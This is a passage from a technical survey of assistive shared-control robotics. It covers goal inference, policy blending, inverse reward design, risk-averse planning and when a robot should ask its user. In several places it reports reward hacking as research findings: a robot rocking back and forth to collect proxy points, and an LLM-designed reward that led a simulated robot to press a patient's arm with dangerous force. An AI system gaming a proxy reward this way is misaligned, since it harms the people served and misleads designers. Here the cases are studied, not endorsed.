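where b is the belief. (The Q_g(u) used earlier to interpret the user's inputs scored the user's push. This one scores the robot's movement.) The robot solves one ordinary planning problem per goal, averages the results and takes the movement with the lowest average.

Suppose the mug is 30 cm to the left and 40 cm ahead of the hand, and the bottle is 30 cm to the right and 40 cm ahead, so that each is 50 cm away. The hand moves at 10 cm per second, the cost is time, and the belief is 50/50. These are the total times if the robot spends the next second on each movement and then goes straight to the right object:

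| Movement for the next second | Seconds if the goal is the mug | Seconds if the goal is the bottle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the mug | 5.00 | 5.82 | 5.41 |
| Straight ahead | 5.24 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| Towards the bottle | 5.82 | 5.00 | 5.41 |
| Stay still | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Moving straight ahead has the lowest average, although it is not the best movement for either object. A predict-then-act robot would stay still.

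A real arm can move in any direction, so Javdani and colleagues have it move down the slope of the averaged cost. In this example, that means drawing equal-length arrows from the hand towards each object, scaling each by its object's probability, and adding them. At 50/50, the sideways parts cancel and the forward parts remain. At 60/40 for the mug, the hand still goes mostly forward but drifts a little to the left. If the hand is exactly between the two objects, the arrows cancel at 50/50 and the robot gives no help. At that position, help grows in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities. With the squared penalty for departing from the user's command, the best movement is the user's command plus a correction down this slope.

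Javdani and colleagues compute Q_g by assuming that the user lets go of the joystick and the robot finishes alone. This makes the calculation fast, and errors in the model of the user then affect only the belief. An object can have many acceptable grasps, 16 in one of their illustrations. The user doesn't mind which one the robot uses, so the object's cost-to-go is the lowest among its grasps.

### What the approximation leaves out

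The averaged cost is never higher than the true cost-to-go and is usually lower. The best plan for each goal has a cost no higher than that of any shared plan for the same goal, so the average of these minimum costs can't exceed the average cost of the best shared plan. Suppose the user's pushes are so unsteady that the robot can't tell which of the two objects the user wants until its hand is level with them. Getting there takes four seconds and the sideways move takes three, so the total is 7 seconds, compared with the 5.24 in the table.

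Planning with the mean cost, as in the previous section, overestimates the cost because it assumes that the robot will learn nothing more about the user's goal. The true cost lies between this estimate and the optimistic one. Javdani and colleagues describe a 2013 system by Kris Hauser that plans on the more pessimistic assumption, follows the plan for a while, then updates its belief and plans again.

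An underestimate does no harm if it is about the same for every movement. It matters when some actions would reveal more about the goal than others, because a robot that assumes it will soon learn the goal anyway will never spend time finding out. In the example with the unsteady user, suppose the robot could stop for one second and ask. It would then need 6 seconds in total, one fewer than if it moved ahead without knowing the goal. But hindsight optimization estimates 6.00 seconds for asking, the same as for staying still, and 5.24 seconds for moving ahead, so the robot moves ahead.

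Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable for shared control, because the user steers continuously and so provides information without being asked. They add that frequent questions would probably annoy people. Fern and colleagues likewise expect that users' first actions will often reveal their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends the approximation to a human and a robot who both plan. It calls the approximation optimistic and "rarely tight for typical POMDPs", but proves that it is exact under fairly mild conditions. If both partners can work out the same unambiguous pairing of goals with actions, the human's first action reveals the goal, so the robot does know it one step later.

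Even with this flaw, averaging over goals can prevent harmful commitments to a single goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses puzzles with doors, keys and gems to compare averaging with a method that draws one goal at random from the belief and follows the best plan for that goal. In some puzzles, the most efficient plan for the most likely goal makes another goal unreachable. Averaging was safer in these puzzles because it kept both likely goals reachable. In one puzzle where the inferred probabilities were wrong, averaging failed, while the random draws sometimes helped by chance.

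### Blending the user's input with one prediction

The main alternative at the time was policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) set out in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*. The robot predicts the most likely goal and works out where its hand should go next to reach it. Call that position P, and the position the user is commanding U. The robot then moves to

(1 − α) × U + α × P

where α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many earlier assistance methods fit this formula with different choices of P and α. They proposed that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. In their experiment, confidence was zero beyond a set distance from the predicted object and rose steadily as the hand came closer.

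In this study, assistance is timid if α stays low even when the robot is confident, and aggressive if the robot takes over as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. Eight students tried both types. A camera tracked their body movements, which the robot arm copied, and they had to use the arm to grasp one of two objects on a table. The robot either predicted the right object or started out predicting the wrong one, and the right object was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed.

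Tasks took 28 seconds on average, and they took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot's initial prediction was wrong than when it was right. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but the robot was wrong in half the tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. When the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly resisted, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them.

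Blending has the advantage of needing only one plan at a time, and it doesn't have to put the costs of different goals on a common scale. But it needs a goal to blend towards. In the example of the mug and the bottle, a blending robot whose confidence depends on the belief gives no help when the belief is split 50/50, even though moving forward would help with both objects.

### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

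Javdani and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2015. Both methods inferred goals in the same way, but one minimised the averaged cost, and the other blended the user's input with help towards the most likely goal. The ten participants had experience in robotics but had never used the system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table, and each participant picked up each object once with each method. They steered the arm with two joysticks, one for horizontal movement and one for height, and pressed a button to close the hand.

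Participants finished faster (p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (p = 0.021) with the averaged cost than with blending. Most individual trials showed the same advantage, which was larger in trials that had taken longer with blending.

The two robots also differed in when they began to help. The blending robot used Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based confidence, so it gave no help until the hand was close to an object, however probable one goal was. The other robot helped from the starting position. The result therefore shows the benefit of helping early at least as much as the benefit of considering several goals. A blending robot that based its confidence on the goals' probabilities, as Jain and Argall's does, could have started sooner.

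The longer journal version (2018), by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, added two experiments. In the feeding task, users steered a fork held by the robot towards a bite of food, using the two-dimensional joystick and three modes described earlier. The predict-then-act robot spent most of its time waiting to become confident about one goal. Bites on one plate lie close together, so for most of the way the same joystick pushes bring the fork closer to all of them. A robot that acts on its whole belief can move the fork towards the plate while it is still uncertain.

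In the third experiment, the user wrapped gift boxes while the robot marked boxes with a pen, and the two had to avoid working on the same box. The robot still had to infer which box the user wanted, but this time in order to choose a different one. The robot that used its whole belief left users idle for less time and collided with them less often than a predict-then-act robot did. The total time for the task was not clearly better. A robot can stay out of its partner's way without finishing the job any sooner, so not every measure of smooth teamwork is a measure of speed.

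### Control or speed

In the grasping experiment, users were faster with the whole-belief robot but tended to prefer blending. Their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the whole-belief robot), with 4 as neutral. When Javdani and colleagues asked whether participants would like to use each system, blending scored 4.90 out of 7 and the whole-belief robot 4.10. With ten participants, neither difference was statistically significant. But participants rated themselves more in control with blending, and one who had become faster with the whole-belief robot still disliked feeling that it had a mind of its own.

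Users' desire for control is a serious objection to judging assistance by time and effort. An assistive arm is meant to give people back some control over their surroundings, and a user who doesn't feel in control of the arm may not want it, however fast it is. Dragan and Srinivasa mention an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control to an autonomous mode for tasks such as grasping. The two modes took about the same time, so keeping control didn't slow the users down.

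Users seem more willing to let the robot take over when it saves them more effort. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, when the robot's prediction was right, people generally preferred aggressive help on hard tasks, and some strongly preferred it even when it saved little time. On easy tasks, opinions were split, and some users chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. The feeding experiment is consistent with this. Steering a fork through three modes is laborious, and users' ratings did not show the lean towards blending seen in the grasping task.

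The recorded movements from the grasping experiment suggest another explanation for the complaints. Participants who preferred blending often pushed against the whole-belief robot. Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the true goal, and some of those pushes opposed that too. In those cases the robot was approaching the right object in a way the user didn't like, because its hand-written cost function left out whatever the user cared about. A participant who preferred the whole-belief robot instead let it do most of the work and pushed only to correct it. This person never pushed in one of the three directions of movement, because the robot's help in that direction always led towards every object.

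The preference for control is a good reason to change what the robot minimises, but a weak reason to make it commit to one goal. The penalty for departing from the user's command already gives some weight to control, and a designer can raise it until the robot does little more than follow the joystick. The right weight probably differs between users. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) similarly think that α should depend on the user as well as on the robot's confidence. One drawback of a compromise movement is that a hand moving between two objects may look to the user as if it is going to neither, and one participant in the grasping experiment complained of unexpected movements.

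### Current practice

Blending the user's input with the robot's remains common, even though other methods assist using the full probability distribution over goals. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 in three leading robotics venues. They counted 32 that use blending and 22 that infer an intent or goal. Assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers. They note that methods like Dragan and Srinivasa's have remained popular, often with a simple weighted combination of the user's and robot's inputs. *Affective Shared Autonomy*, from September 2026, describes continuous blending according to inferred intent as a common formulation.

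The way robots find the possible goals has changed more. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) presents a system that uses a camera on the robot's hand to detect objects the user might want, without a prepared list or training on demonstrations. It then predicts the user's intent and divides control between the user and the robot, much as earlier systems did. Eighteen people took part in its user study. Fu and colleagues' particle-filter system, covered later, keeps a probability distribution over goals that it can revise during the task.

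Blending can also use generative models, which learn to produce actions like those in their training data. *SAPS* (2026) combines the user's steering with a pretrained model that turns camera images and language into robot movements. It also describes an earlier method that adds random noise to the user's action and has a model remove it, which brings the action closer to ones the model has learned. Hagenow and colleagues consider this work immature, noting that such models are still unreliable in unfamiliar settings and that their uncertainty is hard to measure.

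Some systems let the user decide when the robot takes control. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator steers with hand gestures while the robot assists. Once the robot has identified the target, the operator can raise two fingers and then close a fist to have it complete the grasp alone, and can take over again at any time. The robot still has to identify the right object, but it doesn't have to judge when the user wants to hand over control. This suits well-defined grasps better than tasks in which the user keeps changing course, and the user must be able to make the gestures reliably.

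Evidence about what users prefer is still limited. Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' review, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because they included no formal user study. The other papers had a median of ten participants, the same number as the 2015 grasping experiment. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, while people who depend on an assistive arm would use it for years. One participant in the grasping experiment disliked the whole-belief robot at first, came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, and thought more practice might strengthen that preference.

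## Inverse reward design: caution about what the designer left out

A robot that knows which object its user wants still needs a reward or cost function to decide how to fetch it. The designer who writes that function may leave out something the user cares about, as happened in Javdani and colleagues' grasping experiment. The reward function a designer writes, as opposed to the one they intended, is called a proxy reward.

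Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects the robot to encounter only dirt and grass. It then encounters lava, for which her reward function has no sensible value, and a robot that follows the function exactly may drive straight through.

Their proposal, inverse reward design, treats the proxy as evidence about the intended reward and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Alice checked that her function led to good behaviour on dirt and grass, so it is good evidence about those two but no evidence about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly,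 the robot considers what other reward functions the designer could have written.

### What a written reward reveals

The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. Write w* for the true weights and w̃ for the weights in the proxy. The probability that a designer with true weights w* writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(beta × V(w̃, w*))

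where V(w̃, w*) is the true reward that a robot planning with w̃ would earn, on average, in the training environment. This is the Boltzmann model again, with a designer choosing a reward function instead of a user choosing a joystick movement. Bayes' rule then gives the belief

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(beta × V(w̃, w*)) / Z(w*)

where Z(w*) is the sum of exp(beta × V(w′, w*)) over every proxy w′ that the designer could have written.

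Suppose the training map has a short route of 4 steps, one of them on grass, and a detour of 6 steps on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1, and a step on grass also adds the grass weight. The designer can set this weight to −1, which makes the robot cross the grass (a total reward of −5, compared with −6 for the detour), or to −3, which makes it take the detour (−6, compared with −7 for the short route). The designer chooses −3. The robot considers two possible true weights for grass, −4 and 0, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5.

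The detour has a true reward of −6 under both true weights, so with beta = 1 the numerator is always exp(−6) and only Z differs. The other proxy would have sent the robot over the grass, for a true reward of −8 if the true weight is −4, or −4 if it is 0. A designer with a true weight of −4 therefore writes −3 with probability exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−8)) = 0.88, and a designer with a true weight of 0 does so with probability 0.12. The probability that the true weight is −4 rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The exact number in the proxy doesn't matter here, since −30 would have led to the same detour.

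Z has only two terms in this example. A real designer can choose any combination of weights, so Z becomes an integral over infinitely many reward functions, and evaluating each one means solving a planning problem. The robot can't leave Z out, because its value differs between candidates for the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. The second replaces the other proxies with all the other routes the robot could have taken on the training map. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The robot computes how the proxy would make it behave in training, then updates its belief as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour beta times, with a higher beta representing more trust in the designer.

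### A step onto unfamiliar ground

No route on the training map crosses lava, so the weight of lava has no effect on V or Z. The proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's prior belief about lava.

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to weights of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. On a new map, the short route takes 4 steps, one of them over lava, and the detour takes 6.

| Route | Lava −4 | Lava −2 | Lava 0 | Lava 2 | Lava 4 | Mean | Worst case |
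|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over lava | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that plans with the mean reward crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

The second robot avoids lava without knowing that it is dangerous, and it would avoid any other unfamiliar terrain in the same way, including terrain with a true weight of 4, where the detour gives up a reward of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In the table, crossing is better under three of the five weights and worse under one, and if the prior is right, the detour loses 2 on average.

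The designer of the prior also decides how cautious the robot is. If the possible weights ran only from −1 to 1, the worst case for crossing would be −5, and the robot would cross. If they went down to −100, it would accept a detour of up to 103 steps.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. One robot combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning, and another planned with the proxy reward as given. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

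In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the training maps gave the designer no reason to choose its weight carefully. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two terrain sensors that always gave matching readings in training. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as the target and the second read it as grass, so a proxy reward that relies on the first sensor gives lava a high reward. Because the readings matched in training, inverse reward design gives equal probability to reward functions that rely on either sensor, and the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors identify.

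Two harder conditions removed the lava feature. The robot received 50 noisy readings from each cell. The designer had forgotten about lava and wanted to give rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted these values directly to 1,000 sample readings from the three known terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as one of those three.

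The cautious robot largely avoided the lava when it had terrain features or raw readings, and did much better than the literal one. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robot then plans with that label, which omits most of the signs that the cell is unusual.

The results support combining a broad belief with cautious planning, but they don't show what each contributes, because no robot planned with the mean of the same belief. The measure also favours caution, because a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score and none of the unfamiliar terrain was worth visiting.

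### Choosing the worst case

A cautious robot can pick the worst candidate reward function once per route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one red cell and one blue cell. Under one candidate, red is worth −4 and blue 4, and under the other the values are reversed. The two cells add up to 0 under either candidate. If the robot picks the worst candidate separately at each step, they add up to −8, a total that neither candidate gives.

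Choosing per step is more pessimistic, but it worked considerably better in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They think this is because the robot holds only a limited sample of reward functions. When it chooses per step, different samples can capture the dangers of different kinds of terrain, whereas choosing per route requires a single sample that captures them all.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. In the lava example, if the robot measures rewards relative to the detour, the detour scores 0 and the short route scores −2, 0, 2, 4 or 6. The short route's worst case is −2, so the robot takes the detour. If it measures relative to the short route instead, the short route scores 0 and the detour scores 2, 0, −2, −4 or −6, so the robot crosses the lava. The robot chooses the reference option unless another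 is better under every candidate. Planning with the mean avoids this problem because the short route's average is 2 higher than the detour's with either reference.

One reference is the robot's starting state, which makes it stay put when it is very uncertain. Another is the average behaviour in training, so that the robot falls back on that behaviour. A third option is to compare each route with all the others available under the same reward function. Training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

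In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, a robot's route depended on whether they measured rewards in absolute terms or relative to a demonstration. The demonstration crossed only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. The robot planned purely for the worst 5% of cases. With absolute rewards, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the longer route had more of them. It avoided red cells altogether when rewards were measured relative to the demonstration.

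### Where the argument can fail

Inverse reward design can find the true reward, or something close to it, only if the hypothesis set contains such a reward. If the robot in the lava example saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, simulated a related failure in which the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the robot assumed a plain weighted sum. The robot became confident and still performed badly on new maps. Such mistaken confidence is worse than ignorance for a cautious planner, because the planner stops being cautious once the remaining candidate rewards agree.

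The method also assumes that designers make random errors and usually write a reward function that works well in training, but real errors are often systematic. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed experts and found that they overfitted their reward functions. Inverse reward design is well suited to that error, since it relies on a proxy only under the conditions the proxy was made for. But the experts also judged each action by itself, while a learning robot maximises the total reward. For example, if a designer gives a point for every movement towards a cup and takes none away for moving back, the robot may rock back and forth to collect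 points.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a more worrying case from an assistive task. The paper compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot with it and revises it. One robot learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Because this happened in the environment the reward was written for, inverse reward design would treat the hard pressing as behaviour the designer wanted and raise the probability of reward functions that allow it.

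A designer who watches the robot might not notice either. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of trained robots and rated whether they completed the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on table-top manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on the assistive tasks, where success depends on things that are hard to see, like contact force. Two raters is a very small sample, but the explanation is plausible.

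Caution may also do more harm than good. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 random grids in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100. They inferred a belief about the reward from demonstrations, using either slow but accurate sampling or a faster approximation, and planned for either the mean or the worst 10% of cases. They then evaluated all the policies against the belief obtained by sampling.

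| Belief used for planning | Planning for | Average score | Score in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mean | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate | Worst 10% | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Approximate | Mean | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Approximate | Worst 10% | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the accurate belief, caution lowered the average result by 4.4 points and improved the bad cases by 2.2. With the approximate belief, it lowered the average by 16.8 and improved the bad cases by 0.7. Both gains are smaller than their standard errors. Caution seems to lose much more than it gains when the belief is rough, which is also when a designer is most likely to want it. The fast method does remove a practical obstacle, though, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inference has to solve planning problems explicitly. Bajgar and colleagues first infer how good each action is and derive the rewards from that, and their method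 can learn from the raw images of a video game.

Standing still also has a drawback for an assistive robot. A user who can't reach the pill bottle without help gains little from an arm that avoids every unfamiliar object on the table.

### Asking the designer

A robot doesn't have to avoid lava forever if it can learn what reward the designer would give it. Mindermann and colleagues have the designer make a series of small choices instead of writing a single reward function. They illustrate the problem with a single function using a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but doesn't notice that she has left out her dislike of overnight flights. The program later buys an overnight flight because it is cheap.

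Inverse reward design can't correct this, since her final function shows only that the nonstop flight was the best one on offer. In active inverse reward design, she instead chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but choosing the second reveals that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. In general, a perfectly rational designer who chooses once from a long list reveals only the best option, while repeated choices between pairs can reveal the whole ranking.

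In simulations with 20 features, asking the designer to choose from small random sets led to better decisions in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. Questions selected to be informative did better still. The robots planned with the mean reward, so the improvement came from better knowledge rather than caution. Simulated designers gave all the answers, and Mindermann and colleagues had not yet tested whether people can compare reward functions this accurately. *Active Inverse Reward Design* also leaves the lava problem unsolved, because no question about the training environment can reveal the value of something absent from it.

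Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addresses this by continuing to ask after the robot is in use. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches, and the designer answers the same question separately for each environment in a batch. Until the robot has learned enough, it plans cautiously. When each new batch introduced features that had been absent before, the robot needed about 40 belief updates to act optimally, compared with at most 30 when all the features were there from the start. A program that knew the true reward supplied the answers, and a person would have to give a great many of them. (Questions to the user during a task are covered in the next section.)

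*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses preference questions while the designer is still writing the reward function. It keeps the whole region of weights that fit the answers so far, without assigning probabilities within it, and each new answer narrows the region.

### Between the mean and the worst case

Until the answers arrive, the robot needs a rule that is more cautious than maximizing the average reward but less cautious than planning for the worst case. Liampas's simplest alternative subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. Of the four cautious planners in those experiments, the one that subtracted the variance once did best, ahead of those with stronger penalties and the worst-case planner. But subtracting the variance penalizes a route for rewards that might be above average as well as below it. If the lava weights were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the short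 route would average 0 with a variance of 8, for a score of −8. The robot would take the detour, which scores −6, even though crossing is better under all five weights. Liampas describes a milder form of this as "blindness to success", where the robot ignores its goal and stays in places it considers safe.

Conditional value at risk avoids this because it uses only the worst outcomes. With the original lava weights, the worst fifth of cases averages −8 for the short route. Brown and colleagues' BROIL planner can use a belief that comes from inverse reward design. If it puts a weight of λ on the mean and 1 − λ on the average of the worst cases, the short route scores −4λ − 8(1 − λ). When λ is more than one half, this score is above the detour's −6, so the robot crosses the lava.

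This rule still relies on the belief's probabilities, which for lava came straight from the prior. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimated probabilities are least reliable for rare, severe outcomes, which matter most to a cautious planner. Its method replaces the single distribution with a set of plausible ones, which grows when little of the training data resembles the present case. Suppose the probability that lava is worth −4 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, with the rest split equally among the other four weights. The average for crossing then lies between −4 and −6.5, and a robot that guards against the whole range takes the detour. The method predicts outcomes rather than inferring a designer's reward, but it could be useful for that problem too. In the paper's tests, which included reinforcement learning,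 it avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use no prior. They assume only that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits, and they train for the worst reward function consistent with that assumption. The assumption puts no limit on the reward in places the reference policy never goes, so in theory a robot should accept a detour of any length to avoid them. In tests that included simulated traffic control, pandemic response and glucose monitoring, their policies had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward.

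The correlation is a guess, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to choose it. To make the worst case less extreme, they also tried a version limited to weighted sums of known features, but it lost some of its advantage when they evaluated it with features that the proxy had left out.

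## When to ask the user

An assistive robot can ask its user, who knows the goal but may be busy, tired or unable to speak easily. The answer may prevent a serious mistake, but if it would not change what the robot does, the user has answered for no reason.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves if the robot learns something before it acts. For a question, it is

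(lowest expected cost without asking) − Σ_y P(y) × (lowest expected cost after answer y)

where y runs over the possible answers and P(y) is the probability of each. The value can't be negative if the robot interprets answers correctly, because it is free to ignore them. *Value of Information* (2026) then subtracts a cost per question. Its agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a net value above zero.

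In the breakfast example, boiling water has an expected cost of 2.5, and a reliable answer to "Which drink?" lowers the expected cost to 0. The robot should therefore ask when asking costs less than 2.5.

A user who can only nod or shake their head needs yes-or-no questions, which are worth less. If the robot asks whether the user wants a hot drink, the answer is yes with probability 0.75. After a yes, the robot still doesn't know whether the user wants tea or coffee, so it boils water at a cost of 2. After a no, it pours juice at no cost. The average cost is 1.5, so the question is worth 1.0.

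| Question | Expected fall in entropy (bits) | Expected cost after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drink? | 1.56 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A hot drink? | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tea? | 0.97 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Coffee? | 0.93 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The second column shows information gain, which many systems use to choose questions. "A hot drink?" has the lowest information gain of the yes-or-no questions, although it saves the most. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise information gain because it doesn't measure how the answer would help with the task. A robot that used information gain might ask a tea drinker to choose between black and green when either would do.

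### Robots that see no reason to ask

A robot that treats the most likely goal as certain assigns no value to asking the user what they want. If it is certain the user wants tea, it expects the answer "tea" and would make tea whether or not it asked. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that an answer has no positive value as information if it does not change the agent's belief, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions.

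The same robot would never ask about allergies based on its own estimate of the outcome, because it has rounded the 0.5% chance of a nut allergy down to zero. A reliable answer is worth 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, since it prevents the one bad outcome, but the robot calculates its value as zero. A designer can still make the robot ask, for example whenever the two most likely goals have similar probabilities.

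Hindsight optimization has the opposite fault. As in the example of the unsteady user, it assigns no value to asking because it assumes that the next step will reveal the goal anyway. At breakfast, this could keep the robot waiting indefinitely. Suppose that pausing for ten seconds carries a penalty of 0.1, and that asking takes the same ten seconds and adds a penalty of 0.5 for the interruption. The estimated penalties are 0.1 for pausing, 0.6 for asking and 2.5 for boiling water, so the robot pauses. If the user does nothing, the robot repeats the calculation ten seconds later and pauses again, although asking would have revealed the goal for a penalty of 0.6. Asking doesn't change the kitchen, so its estimate is always the estimate for pausing plus the interruption penalty, and a robot that can pause will never ask.

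### Simulating the answers

The breakfast table lists every goal and action, which a designer can't do for most household tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, uses a language model to fill in the missing parts. The model proposes several goals the user might have and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, the program draws one of these goals, simulates the user's answer, updates the belief and looks for the best action under it. Another call to a language model scores how well each action serves each goal. The program averages the results, subtracts the costs and asks only if asking scores higher than acting.

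In a test of household planning, REVOIR's plans satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than a system that always asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that language models without this calculation generally asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, so more reasoning alone doesn't lead a model to ask when it should. Language models simulated the users in these tests, though REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulated one.

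REVOIR can also account for what the user will say after the robot acts. Suppose the user can point out a wrong drink and the robot can replace it, for a total cost of 3 instead of 10. Making tea then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is lower than the cost of boiling water, and a full answer is worth only 1.8. In a question-answering test where corrections had a low cost, REVOIR often calculated no benefit from asking first. Corrections can't replace a question about allergies, because they come too late.

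REVOIR is limited by looking only one question ahead. Suppose each yes-or-no question at breakfast costs 1.2. No single question is worth that much, so a robot using REVOIR boils water without asking, at a cost of 2.5. But it could ask "Tea?" and, after a no, "Coffee?", which would always identify the drink at an average cost of 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.92. Starting with "A hot drink?" would cost 2.1 on average, because the robot would need a second question more often. Choosing by information gain therefore gives the better first question here. This seems a reasonable method if the robot will keep asking until it knows the goal, but less so if it will act after a single answer.

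### Confidence thresholds

Many robots use a simpler rule and ask when their confidence is below a threshold. This rule works as well as the full calculation if all errors are equally bad, no compromise between goals is available, and the designer sets the threshold by weighing the consequences of an error against the burden of asking.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, do this for a simulated arm that has failed at a task and has to find out why. The hidden fact is the cause of the failure rather than the user's goal, but the decision has the same form. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it costs 11 − 10p on average. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time, and after an unhelpful answer the robot falls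 back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore costs

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Asking and not asking are equally good at p = 0.59, so the robot should ask when p is lower. With perfectly reliable answers, the threshold would be 0.70. The threshold falls as the penalty for asking rises, from 0.82 at a penalty of 1 to 0.24 at a penalty of 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

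A threshold is also useful only if the robot's confidence predicts whether it is right. Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and found that the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type they examined, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start cut the rate at which models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. A fourfold change in the penalty for asking did not change how often the models asked. Pathak and Krishna recommend using each model's measured accuracy on past failures instead of its stated confidence.

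They also found that some questions are unnecessary because the robot can get the answer from its own sensors. When an object had slipped from the gripper, a classifier using the robot's force sensors identified the cause 99% of the time, while no classifier using camera images was right more than 55% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to correct for unreliable confidence. It produces a set of options that contains the right one with a probability the designer chooses. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, works in four steps:

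1. A language model proposes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. For calibration, the designers collect N example scenarios and mark the right option in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. The designers choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
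4. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If there is only one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from the set.

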